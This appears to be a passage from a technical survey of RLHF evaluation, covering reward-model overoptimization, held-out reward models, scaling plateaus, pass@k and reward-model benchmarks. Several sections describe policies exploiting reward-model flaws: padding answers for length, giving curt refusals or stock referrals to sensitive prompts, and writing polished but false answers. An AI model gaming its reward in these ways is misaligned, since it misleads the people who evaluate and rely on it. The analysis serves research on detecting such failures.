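The researchers also compared their reward model with ROUGE, a standard automatic metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. People preferred summaries optimized for the reward model to those optimized for ROUGE. ROUGE doesn't reward a good point made in different words, and it can score a garbled summary highly if it contains the right phrases. Collecting more human comparisons can improve a learned reward model, but it can't correct these errors in ROUGE, which is a fixed formula.

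### A reward model trained on the other half of the data

Bai and colleagues described having crowdworkers compare snapshots of a policy during training as a rigorous test, but a slow and expensive one. For a cheaper check, they borrowed the idea of a test set from ordinary machine learning. They split their main dataset of about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained separate reward models on each half, at seven sizes from 13M to 52B parameters. They then trained the policy using a reward model from one half and scored its answers with reward models from the other half, which had no influence on training.

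To make scores from different reward models comparable, the researchers subtracted each model's average score on several thousand held-out samples. They also set the KL penalty so low that it hardly mattered. It took only 0.1 off the reward at 100 nats, and their runs typically stayed below that.

The scores from the training reward model and the held-out reward model rose together until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples (answers it had generated itself). After that, the training reward model gave a higher average score. The scores eventually diverged in every run.

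Such a gap means that the training score overstates the gain, which can happen while the answers are still improving. By the distinction in Lambert's textbook, this experiment is closer to overfitting than to overoptimization, although Lambert uses it to illustrate the latter. The two reward models are trained to predict the same crowdworkers' choices and differ only in which comparisons they were trained on. In overoptimization, a second model of the same choices may share the first one's flaws and also give the policy a high score.

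Larger reward models were more robust to overoptimization. Small policies trained against reward models of their own size eventually scored worse on a 52B reward model than policies of the same sizes trained against a 52B model. Scores from larger held-out models also differed more between strong and weak policies. This agrees with the later results from gold reward models, but the evidence is limited. The scores again came from a reward model, and some of the runs became unstable and ended early. Nearly all the comparisons used to train the reward models in the experiment were between answers from 52B models, so answers from much smaller policies were unlike most of the training data.

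### Errors that both halves share

Bai and colleagues warned that the check was not conclusive because both reward models might fail in the same way. A simple model shows how much this could hide. Suppose each reward model's score for an answer is

score = true quality + shared error + own error

The shared error is the same for both reward models and comes from whatever their data have in common, such as the crowdworkers' taste for long answers. The own error comes from the particular comparisons each model happened to see. Let all the terms be independent bell curves, with a variance of 1 for true quality, and suppose that optimization raises the training score by 2 points. Each term then contributes to the rise in proportion to its variance. The held-out score rises by the part due to quality plus the part due to the shared error:

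| Variance of own error | Variance of shared error | Rise in training score | Rise in held-out score | Rise in true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 1.29 |

If the two reward models share no error, the held-out score measures the true gain exactly. If they share all their error, their scores agree perfectly even though half of the gain is false.

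The last row shows what could happen as a project collects more comparisons from the same crowdworkers, which reduces each model's own error but not the error they share. The gap between the two scores falls from 25% of the apparent gain in the second row to 3%, but the false part of the gain falls only from 50% to 35%. When a large dataset is split in half, close agreement between the two scores is therefore weak evidence that the gain is real, though a wide gap is good evidence that part of it is false.

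In this model true quality never falls, but it can fall if the reward models share a bias. Suppose both reward models add 0.2 points for each extra sentence. Readers do the same up to five sentences, but each sentence after that lowers their rating by 0.2 points. A policy that lengthens its responses from five sentences to ten then scores one point higher on both reward models and one point lower with readers.

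The 2022 experiment had little chance of showing such an effect because it limited answers to 32 tokens, or roughly two dozen words, which left the policy no room to ramble. The held-out score may be less informative for projects that allow long answers.

The two halves had much in common. At one stage, about 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of the data. All the reward models had also been trained first on the same kind of comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. When Anthropic's researchers judged a sample of the pairs, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, so even a reward model that predicted the crowdworkers' choices perfectly would often have differed from the researchers.

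Earlier in the project, a shared flaw led many policies to give the same exaggerated answer to anything sensitive, such as recommending therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. For the harmlessness data, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the *more* harmful of two answers. The reward model could learn from this data what to avoid, but little about how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request, so a curt refusal or a stock referral could score very well.

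Splitting that dataset would probably not have revealed the problem, because both halves had the same gap. Bai and colleagues instead found a sign of it by looking at helpfulness and harmlessness separately. The policy's harmlessness scores were in the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores were in the normal range. This is much the same warning sign as the 99th percentile in the summarization experiment, and a single average over all prompts would have hidden it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

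Polished but false answers are another likely shared weakness. In a separate test, the reward model strongly preferred a detailed explanation of US presidential elections to an admission of ignorance, although the explanation gave the total number of electors as 270, which is the number needed to win, instead of 538. All three of the reward model's confident mistakes in that test followed this pattern. Anthropic's researchers wrote the false answer, so it was unlike the reward model's training data, but a policy optimized for high scores could learn to write something similar.

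### A straight line that doesn't measure quality

Bai and colleagues also noticed that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of KL for much of training. A small example shows why this might happen. Suppose a policy gives each of two answers half the time, and one scores a point higher. Raising the better answer's probability to 55% adds 0.05 to the average reward and 0.005 nats to the KL. Raising it to 60% instead adds 0.10 to the reward and 0.020 nats to the KL. The gain doubled while the KL quadrupled, so the gain is proportional to √KL.

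KL is at its minimum of zero when training starts, so a small change to the policy barely raises it. The starting policy doesn't maximize the reward, so the same change moves the reward immediately. The researchers took the straight line between reward and √KL as a hint that most of their training stayed within the range where this reasoning works. That is uncertain, since a KL of tens of nats is a large change. The line doesn't prove that the policy has changed only a little, because if scores follow a bell curve, the best achievable reward also grows with √KL at much greater distances.

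They hoped the pattern could make training more predictable. The lines were roughly parallel for policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model. If that holds in general, a developer could estimate a large policy's final proxy reward from its starting score and the slope measured on a small policy. But the line is based on proxy scores, not human judgements, and the gold reward model experiments showed that a proxy score can keep rising after true quality has begun to fall.

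### What the crowdworkers preferred

Bai and colleagues tested their final models with crowdworkers, who chatted with two snapshots of a policy at once and chose the better reply at each turn. The researchers converted these choices into Elo scores. The policies improved considerably during training, but by much less than the reward model predicted.

Part of the shortfall came from comparing scores on different conversations. The reward model's prediction used a fixed set of prompts, where the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had written. In the crowdworkers' chats, the models under test wrote every reply. When the researchers applied the reward model to those chats, its predicted gain was much closer to the human result. Errors in the reward model therefore don't explain all of the gap between a proxy curve and a human curve, and a fair comparison requires people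 and the reward model to score the same answers.

Adding up score differences may also exaggerate gains. If one snapshot leads a second by 2 points and the second leads a third by 2, the reward model predicts that people will prefer the better one 88% of the time in each pair. The first then leads the third by 4 points, which implies a 98% win rate, or an Elo gap of about 700, but human preferences may not add up this way. The researchers also had the reward model pick a winner in each exchange and recalculated the Elo scores from those choices. This made little difference, so the main problem was disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same replies, not the sizes of the scores.

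Crowdworkers also rated best-of-n sampling, with n set to 1, 4, 16 and 64. Higher values of n clearly did better all the way to 64, which is a KL divergence of only about 3.2 nats by the usual formula. These human ratings support the rising part of the best-of-n curve, but they don't reach a peak.

The reward model was less reliable on better answers. The final version ranked 74% of test pairs correctly when the answers came from the earliest models, 70% when they came from best-of-n sampling, and 67% when they came from policies already trained with RLHF. Better answers are harder to tell apart, so some of this decline would occur even with a very good reward model. To counter the decline, the researchers had crowdworkers compare answers from each new policy and retrained the reward model on those comparisons roughly once a week.

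They tested this remedy by training two 52B policies with the same settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest models. The other used the same number, about 15,000 each from the earliest models, best-of-n sampling and RLHF policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. Since the amount of data was equal, the gain must have come from which answers people had compared. A curve that shows RLHF levelling off with more comparisons could therefore reflect stale data rather than a limit of the method.

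### Measurements since then

In the summarization experiment, human ratings peaked and then declined, while in the other experiment, crowdworker ratings improved less than predicted. A developer today can't use either result to determine how many nats of KL or how many training steps are safe, because that depends on the reward model, its data and the policy.

The later curves in the previous section all come from models acting as judges, and none of those studies measured the whole curve again with people. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues still listed tests with human preferences and with trained policies as future work.

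## Does RLHF plateau? How the metric shapes the trend

Claims about whether RLHF keeps producing gains as it is scaled up rest mostly on benchmark scores, because there are few human ratings. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9B to 200B parameters, in one of the broader tests of this question. They concluded that RLHF gives diminishing returns and scales less efficiently than pretraining, the initial training on web text. Their curves do flatten, but the cause could be the method, the particular reward model, the benchmark or the units on the axis.

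### Gains that shrink early

Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GLM4-9B, an open Chinese model, on example answers and then trained it further with PPO or GRPO. Their reward models learned from comparisons between answers for chat, and from labels marking each answer correct or incorrect for math and code. Only about 40% of the data was general chat.

The tests focused even more on correctness. They included MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science), LiveCodeBench (programming), GSM8K (school word problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions). Only AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark scored by an LLM judge, measured general answer quality. The paper doesn't name the judge. The study is therefore mainly evidence about whether RLHF makes correct answers more frequent, and much weaker evidence about whether people like the answers.

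These are the PPO results for the 9B policy, as percentages of correct answers:

| Reward model and answers per prompt | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 48.2 | 27.8 | 21.0 | 85.3 | 71.4 |
| 9B, 4 answers | 51.4 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 85.0 | 71.0 |
| 9B, 16 answers | 52.8 | 31.5 | 24.3 | 85.5 | 71.1 |
| 32B, 4 answers | 53.5 | 32.6 | 24.3 | 86.5 | 70.4 |
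| 32B, 16 answers | 53.3 | 33.0 | 25.0 | 87.2 | 69.4 |

Sampling more answers per prompt during training helped most between one answer and four. With the 32B reward model, going from 4 to 16 raised the average of the five benchmarks by only 0.1 points, partly because MMLU fell by a point. The average of the other four rose by 0.4 points, on top of the 3.6 that RLHF with 4 answers had already added. Returns still diminish, but how sharply depends on which benchmarks are averaged. On AlignBench, 16 answers per prompt gave a markedly worse score.

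The larger reward model added 1.2 points to the five-benchmark average with 4 sampled answers and 0.6 with 16. Its advantage on reasoning and coding was small but consistent. The policy trained with the 32B reward model scored higher in all 16 comparisons, which covered PPO and GRPO, both sample counts and four benchmarks. All 16 involve the same two reward models, so some of the difference could be particular to that pair. On AlignBench, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have overfitted noise in the preference data.

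The reward rose steadily as training went through the more than 200,000 prompts the researchers had collected, but accuracy on tasks such as MATH and LiveCodeBench climbed quickly and then almost levelled off. Larger policies gained less from RLHF. With a 32B reward model, the average gain on MATH, GPQA and LiveCodeBench fell from 4.4 points for a 9B policy to 1.9 for a 200B policy.

### Limits of RLHF and limits of the setup

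A benchmark ceiling can't explain the early plateau on MATH, because the 9B policy still failed almost half the problems. It failed an even larger share on GPQA and LiveCodeBench. Accuracy on GSM8K was already above 85%, so a ceiling could limit gains there.

The rising reward shows that training was still producing answers that the reward model scored higher. Some of the increase may have come from better chat answers, which math tests don't measure, and some from exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Plots of reward and math accuracy can't distinguish these explanations, but human ratings of the chat answers could.

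When Hou and colleagues used their reward models for best-of-n on the test questions, accuracy rose considerably more than it did through PPO. The reward models could evidently identify better answers than the policy had learned to give, which suggests that PPO itself was part of the bottleneck. The comparison isn't quite even, because best-of-n allows several attempts at each question and the trained policy had only one.

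The scale of the horizontal axis also affects whether a trend looks like a plateau. Suppose accuracy rises by one point every time the number of prompts doubles, starting from 1,000. By 200,000 prompts it has risen by 7.6 points, 4.3 of them in the first tenth of the run. This looks like an early plateau on a linear axis but is a straight line on a logarithmic one. Researchers usually plot pretraining on logarithmic axes, so a fair comparison with RLHF needs the same axes for both.

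Larger policies gain less from RLHF, and a higher starting point probably explains only part of the drop. The 9B policy began at an average of 32.3% on the three benchmarks, so its 4.4-point gain removed about 6.5% of its errors. The 200B policy gained 1.9 points. It would have had to start at about 71% for that gain to remove the same share of errors, and at about 88% for it to multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A model from 2024 is unlikely to have averaged that much on tests as hard as these.

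A 32B reward model may also score a 200B policy's answers less accurately than a 9B policy's. But the gains shrank with a 200B reward model as well, so reward model size can't be the whole explanation. In the gold reward model experiments, a larger policy also started out better and gained less from the same proxy. A better test of RLHF's limits would retrain the reward model on each policy's own answers. Bai and colleagues' weekly retraining gives some reason to expect this would help.

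The reward models themselves kept improving with more data. In a separate experiment on 11,000 math questions, Hou and colleagues varied either the number of questions or the number of solutions per question, from 5 to 40. Increasing either one helped, but for the same total amount of data, adding questions helped more, and accuracy rose almost linearly as they did so. Aouad and colleagues' data couldn't separate these two ways of growing a dataset. The labels in Hou and colleagues' experiment marked correctness, so the result may not carry over to human comparisons. The experiment also measured only best-of-n, so it doesn't show whether a better reward model trains a better policy.

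### Units that bend a curve

Win rates flatten as they approach 100%, even when a model improves steadily. Suppose each doubling of the training data adds 100 Elo points against a fixed opponent. Starting from an even match, the win rate goes from 50% to 64%, 76%, 85% and 91%, so the gain per doubling shrinks from about 14 percentage points to 6. Plotted against the number of doublings, the win rate appears to plateau while the Elo score rises in a straight line. If each model instead faced the one before it, the win rate would be 64% every time.

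Elo has the opposite weakness at high win rates, where it magnifies noise. Going from a 98% to a 99% win rate adds 122 Elo points, but in 500 comparisons the difference is five wins.

Accuracy behaves in much the same way. If every doubling of data halves a model's errors, accuracy goes from 80% to 90%, 95% and 97.5%, and each gain is half the last. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a logarithm straightens such curves in pretraining. They fitted the accuracy Q to the training compute C with

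−log Q = A / C^α

where A and α are constants for each benchmark. If a tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q, a model that starts at 10% accuracy moves to 32%, 56%, 75%, 87%, 93% and 96%. Raw accuracy traces an S, with its largest gain in the second step, while −log Q falls by the same factor each time. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller models and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times the compute, with an average error of 2 percentage points. They studied only pretraining, so the same formula may not describe RLHF.

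Two results from Hou and colleagues' PPO run with the 32B reward model and 16 answers per prompt show how much the unit matters:

| Measure of the gain | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after | 48.2% to 53.3% | 85.3% to 87.2% |
| Percentage points gained | 5.1 | 1.9 |
| Share of errors removed | 9.8% | 12.9% |
| Reduction in −log accuracy | 13.8% | 13.9% |
| Odds of a correct answer multiplied by | 1.23 | 1.17 |

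Accuracy rose by more than twice as many percentage points on MATH as on GSM8K. Errors fell by a larger share on GSM8K, and log accuracy rose by nearly the same amount on both. The best unit depends on the purpose. Someone who must check every answer may care most about the number of errors left, while someone predicting the next training run may prefer the unit that gives the straightest line.

Scores need correcting at both ends of the scale. On a four-option test, guessing gives 25%, so Krajewski and colleagues subtract the chance score and divide by the difference between chance and 100%, which turns a score of 62.5% into 50%. At the top, their main formula uses 100% as the maximum score, but mislabeled and ambiguous questions can make that impossible to reach. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model scoring 94% has almost nothing left to gain, but a logarithm based on a 100% ceiling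 won't show this. They therefore also give a version with a lower ceiling.

Changing units barely changes the early plateau on MATH. Accuracy stayed near 50%, and over a few percentage points in that range, raw accuracy, odds and log accuracy change almost in proportion to one another.

### One attempt or many

A change of units can't reverse the order of two models' average scores on a test, but a change in the number of attempts can. Pass@1 is the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, then

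pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and a benchmark score is the average over problems. Imagine two problems that a base model solves 10% of the time each. Training raises one to 60% and lowers the other to zero. Pass@1 rises from 10% to 30%, but pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern across math, code and visual reasoning. Their rewards came from checking final answers or running tests, with no reward model and no human judgement. In one experiment they trained a 7B model with GRPO on 2,000 math problems and tested it on 821 others:

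| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The same run improves quickly, levels off or declines depending on the column. The growing gap between the first two columns is ordinary overfitting. Yue and colleagues interpreted the last column as evidence that training made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve, but less able to solve some that the base model solved only occasionally.

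One objection is that allowing many attempts rewards guessing. Answers in AIME, an American school competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) proposes counting a problem as solved only if some minimum share of the answers is correct. With a minimum of one half, the base model in the two-problem example scores zero and the trained one scores 50%. This change also alters the ranking of popular training algorithms.

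Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a solution as correct only if both its answer and its reasoning were right. By this measure, the trained 32B model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME tests at every k up to 1,024, but it showed no improvement on Minerva, a test with many physics questions. The result depends on an 8B LLM judge that graded the reasoning several times, and the researchers checked only some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also read solutions by hand, for the hardest AIME problems that each model solved. The base model had at least one valid solution to 5 out of 6 (they left out an ambiguous seventh) and the trained model to 4 out of 6, so lucky guesses don't explain all of the base model's successes, though these samples are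 tiny.

Later work suggests that RL's effect on pass@k follows no general rule. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) most often found that pass@1 rose while pass@1024 fell, especially in math. But on the BoxNet puzzle, training a 14B model on math raised both pass@1, from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024, from 34% to 51%. Adding code to the training data reversed the direction of the change in pass@1024 on a programming benchmark. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise attributes the reversals between small and large k to how training shifts success between problems, not to an absolute limit on what the base model can do.

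At large k, pass@k depends mainly on problems that a model solves about once in k tries, and these barely affect pass@1. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the whole curve from k = 1 to 256. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends pass@1 for claims about reliability and pass@k for claims about what a model can solve in repeated attempts. In practice, pass@k is useful when something, such as software tests, can pick out the correct answer. A chat user who gets one reply benefits only from gains in pass@1.

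Drawing exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate of pass@k. The standard method draws a larger number n, counts the c correct ones and calculates the chance that a random group of k contains at least one of them:

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With 2 correct answers out of 10, for example, the estimate of pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

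### Forecasting where a curve will flatten

If curves flatten predictably, a developer could estimate the ceiling before paying for the whole run. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours testing this idea. They too used checkable rewards, mainly for math problems, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

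R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been reached, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. In the paper's longest run, which trained an 8B model for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to data from the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%.

The forecast was accurate, but most of the gain came before the period it covered. With the fitted values for that run (B = 1.70, C_mid about 10,900 GPU-hours), the model had made 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000. The second half of the run therefore tested the forecast on a rise of at most 3 percentage points.

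The estimated ceiling also depends on the formula. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 100% when the fit began at 1,500 GPU-hours and 74% when it began at 5,000. The S-curve gave 64.5% both times, which is a good reason to prefer it for this run.

Khatri and colleagues fitted their curves to accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training dataset. They also plotted results on separate benchmarks, including AIME, but didn't fit curves to those. Their forecasts therefore apply to new problems like those in the training data. In runs with smaller batches, accuracy on the separate benchmarks stalled early while accuracy on the held-out problems kept rising, so a team could have seen either a plateau or steady progress in the same model, depending on which problems it used for testing.

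Cheng and colleagues tested such forecasts on separate benchmarks. They fitted an S-curve and a logarithmic curve, which never levels off, to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350. The two curves were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the math-only run followed the logarithmic curve more closely, while the run on math and code leveled off as the S-curve predicted. Forecasts were reliable for math but less so for coding and planning. A good fit to the early steps is therefore weak evidence about whether a run will plateau.

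The training recipe can also cause a plateau. Khatri and colleagues raised the fitted ceiling from 52% to 61% in one setup just by using higher numerical precision in the model's final layer. Some of the plateau that Hou and colleagues found could likewise come from details of their setup that a better recipe would change. The rewards in Khatri and colleagues' runs came from checking answers, so their curves show that training can level off without a learned reward model, but don't measure how far a policy can exploit one.

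### A predictable metric can still be the wrong one

Some metrics are easier to forecast than others. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics for agents playing the video games Starpilot and Craftax. The first was mean return, the average number of points per game. The second was an Elo score calculated from win rates. Agents played the same game instances separately, and the agent with the higher score on an instance was counted as the winner.

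Elo rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. At ten times the compute used for fitting, Elo predictions missed by about 6 percentage points of win rate in each game. At a hundred times, they were about 80 Elo points too high, an error of about 11 percentage points. Mean return extrapolated much worse, and in Craftax the formula didn't even fit the existing data. Scores in these games can jump sharply when an agent learns a new skill, and Elo removes the jumps by ignoring the size of each win.

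That is useful for planning a training run, but it doesn't make Elo a better measure of what matters. An agent gets the same rating whether it wins every game by one point or by a hundred. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is relative to the agents in the comparison and has no direct meaning in terms of the task. In Craftax, some agents stopped fighting enemies as they learned to enter a dungeon, and a single rating can't show that trade-off.

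An RLHF policy could similarly gain Elo points for friendlier answers while becoming less accurate. If an LLM judge favors length, its ratings could rise smoothly as answers get longer. Public leaderboards also have biases. The proxy reward in Bai and colleagues' runs was also predictable, but it overstated the improvement that crowdworkers saw. Testing whether a metric is valid requires comparing it with the outcome it stands for.

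### Checkpoints, seeds and error bars

Training runs save many checkpoints, and choosing the one with the best test score inflates the result. If a model's true accuracy stays at 50% throughout a run, each measurement on a 500-question test has a standard error of 2.2 points. If the errors were independent, the best of 10 checkpoints would score 3.4 points too high on average. But the checkpoints all answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.75, the best checkpoint would still score 1.7 points too high on average, nearly as much as the 1.9 points that Hou and colleagues' 200B policy gained from RLHF.

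Picking the checkpoint with the best test score is best-of-n selection with the test score as the proxy, and it also distorts the trend. With 40 checkpoints instead of 10, the best score's expected excess over the true score grows from 1.7 to 2.4 points, so longer training appears to help slightly even when the model hasn't changed. A plot of the best score so far can also never fall, which would hide any decline from overoptimization. The remedy is to choose the checkpoint on one set of questions and report its score on another. Likewise, once a team has used human ratings to pick a checkpoint, it needs new ratings to measure the gain.

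Changing the random seed, which affects things like the order of the data and the sampled answers, can also change the result. Khatri and colleagues repeated one setup three times and found that the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 points either way, so they treated differences under 2 points as noise. With only three runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the one measured, if results follow a bell curve. Zheng and colleagues used 10 seeds per setting in their main comparison, but they trained small game-playing agents, which are much easier to rerun than large language models.

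An error bar covers only the variation that the researchers sampled. Sampling 16 answers to each question reduces the effect of chance in individual answers on the score, but doesn't show how the score would change with other questions or another training run. In RLHF, the reward model is another source of variation, so a full test of whether larger reward models help would require training several of each size.

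Hou and colleagues give no error bars for the accuracies in their comparison of reward models and algorithms. If the gains of the 9B and 200B policies each had a margin of error of 2 points, the 2.5-point difference between them would have a margin of 2.8 points and could be due to chance. Chance is less likely because the gains shrank with policy size under more than one reward model, but establishing the size of the effect would require repeated runs.

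## Do reward model benchmarks predict the trained model?

Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually benchmark the reward models first. A reward model benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with answers already labeled as better or worse, and the usual score is ranking accuracy. Running a typical 8B reward model on the 1,865 prompts of RewardBench 2, a leading benchmark, takes about eight minutes. Benchmarking saves compute only if a higher score leads to a better policy. It usually does for best-of-n sampling, but the evidence is much weaker for reinforcement learning.

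### One correct answer among four

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* to improve on the original RewardBench, on which strong reward models were scoring above 90%. In five of the new benchmark's six domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and a reward model succeeds only if it scores the correct answer highest. Random guessing therefore succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% on a benchmark that uses pairs of answers. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots, which reduces the risk that a reward model was trained on them. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

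| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | A factual error, in some cases a planted one | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program that checks the rule |
| Math | 183 | A wrong result | A majority vote among model answers, then a manual check |
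| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request it should refuse | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | It answers a slightly different question | The answering model saw an altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | It is wrong where many answers would be right | Questions and answers written by hand, with AI help |

The Ties domain has its own scoring. For example, a prompt to name a color of the rainbow has seven right answers. The reward model should score all of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the gaps among the right ones. Training with a reward model that scores "red" much higher than "green" would teach a policy to always say "red".

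These labels are more objective than one person's preference, but some still depend on judgement. For example, one safety item counts a refusal as the correct response to a request for instructions for a homemade tattoo gun, and not every developer would agree. For factuality, the researchers discarded about 30% of the items because the two LLMs disagreed, but both LLMs could have made the same mistake on some of the items that were kept. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so one prompt in Ties, which has fewer prompts, counts almost five times as much as one in Focus.

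### Best-of-16 and PPO give different answers

Malik and colleagues tested whether the score predicts anything useful. They had an early version of Tulu 3, an open 8B model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 answers to each question in seven tests covering areas such as math, code, factual recall and chat. Each of 113 reward models then picked one answer per question. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average result of its picks was 0.87. This correlation is strong, but picking the best of 16 answers is much the same task as picking the best of four, as the benchmark requires.

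The 95% interval around that correlation would be 0.82 to 0.91 if the 113 cases were independent, but they probably aren't, because the team had trained 120 reward models for the project and many differed only in their training settings. The researchers also deliberately chose a fairly weak model to write the answers. Stronger models got so many questions right that the choice of reward model made less difference, so the correlation may be lower for the policies developers train today. It may also be lower in specialized areas. *PRMB* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.63 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-n results on counselling dialogues, although it measured quality only by textual similarity to a reference reply.

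Malik and colleagues then trained the same Tulu model with PPO against 17 of their reward models and averaged the results over nine tests. Before PPO, the model scored 54.1.

| Reward models | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 built on Tulu 3, with data like the PPO prompts | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| 3 built on Tulu 3, with reversed labels | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
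| 2 built on Tulu 3, with data unlike the PPO prompts | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| 3 built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The nine reward models in the first row produced almost equally good policies, although their benchmark scores spanned nearly 19 points. The lowest scorer among them produced a slightly better policy (60.2) than the highest (59.8). The three reward models with the best benchmark scores of all produced much worse policies, and one barely changed the policy's score. These three came from a different lineage. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tulu 3 share a pretrained base, but different teams did the later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The experiment doesn't establish why a different lineage hurt PPO so much but not best-of-16 sampling.

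Across all 17 runs, benchmark score and PPO result have a correlation of 0.72, but without the three reward models that the team deliberately spoiled by reversing labels, the correlation is −0.72. For the remaining 14 reward models, benchmark score still has a correlation of about 0.65 with best-of-16 results. A very low score is therefore a good reason to reject a reward model, but a high score isn't enough reason to choose one. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a top-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model.

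Checking a second benchmark wouldn't have helped much. The 17 reward models' scores on RewardBench 2, the original RewardBench and three other tests correlated with one another at 0.89 to 0.98, and the reward models built on Llama scored well on all five.

The outcomes for the PPO policies were test scores, and nobody rated the policies' answers. Each score was the best among several saved checkpoints, so it could hide a policy that improved and then collapsed.

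### Outcomes that people judged

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did use human judges. They picked nine popular reward models that did well on the original RewardBench. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, each reward model's top-ranked answer became the "chosen" answer and a random lower-ranked one became the "rejected" answer. They then trained a copy of the Llama model on each of the nine resulting datasets with DPO. They put the nine trained models and some unmodified models on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors, who have their own biases, vote between two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes in six days.

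The policies' ratings ranged from 1172 to 1216, compared with 1178 for the starting model. By the Elo formula, the best policy would beat the worst in about 56% of comparisons. Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points, which is small enough to distinguish the top policies from the bottom ones but not policies with adjacent ratings. Four of the nine reward models produced policies rated slightly below the starting model, though the differences are within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340B parameters, produced the lowest-rated policy.

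The researchers compared these ratings with many benchmark scores, which they published as Preference Proxy Evaluations. One part of the benchmark contains 16,038 earlier Arena votes on answers from 20 models. Another contains questions with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from the same model. Plain ranking accuracy on the human votes predicted the new ratings best, with a correlation of 0.77. Scoring each reward model on its weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation to 0.80, which fits the idea that a policy can exploit any domain where its reward model is weak.

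How well a reward model ranked the 20 models overall had almost no relation to the outcome. This makes sense because training requires a reward model to tell good answers from bad ones by the same model. A reward model that recognized each developer's style might rank the 20 models correctly without being able to do that.

Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with people's ratings. This is weak evidence against RewardBench, because the researchers had chosen reward models that scored well on it, and a benchmark that separates bad reward models from good ones can still be useless for ranking the good ones.

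With only nine data points, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.22 to 0.95, so the relationship could be anything from weak to almost perfect. The difference between 0.77 and 0.80 is therefore meaningless. The researchers also tried many combinations of metric and category. With nine data points, the best of ten independent metrics would typically show a correlation of about 0.5 even if none of them had any connection to the outcome.

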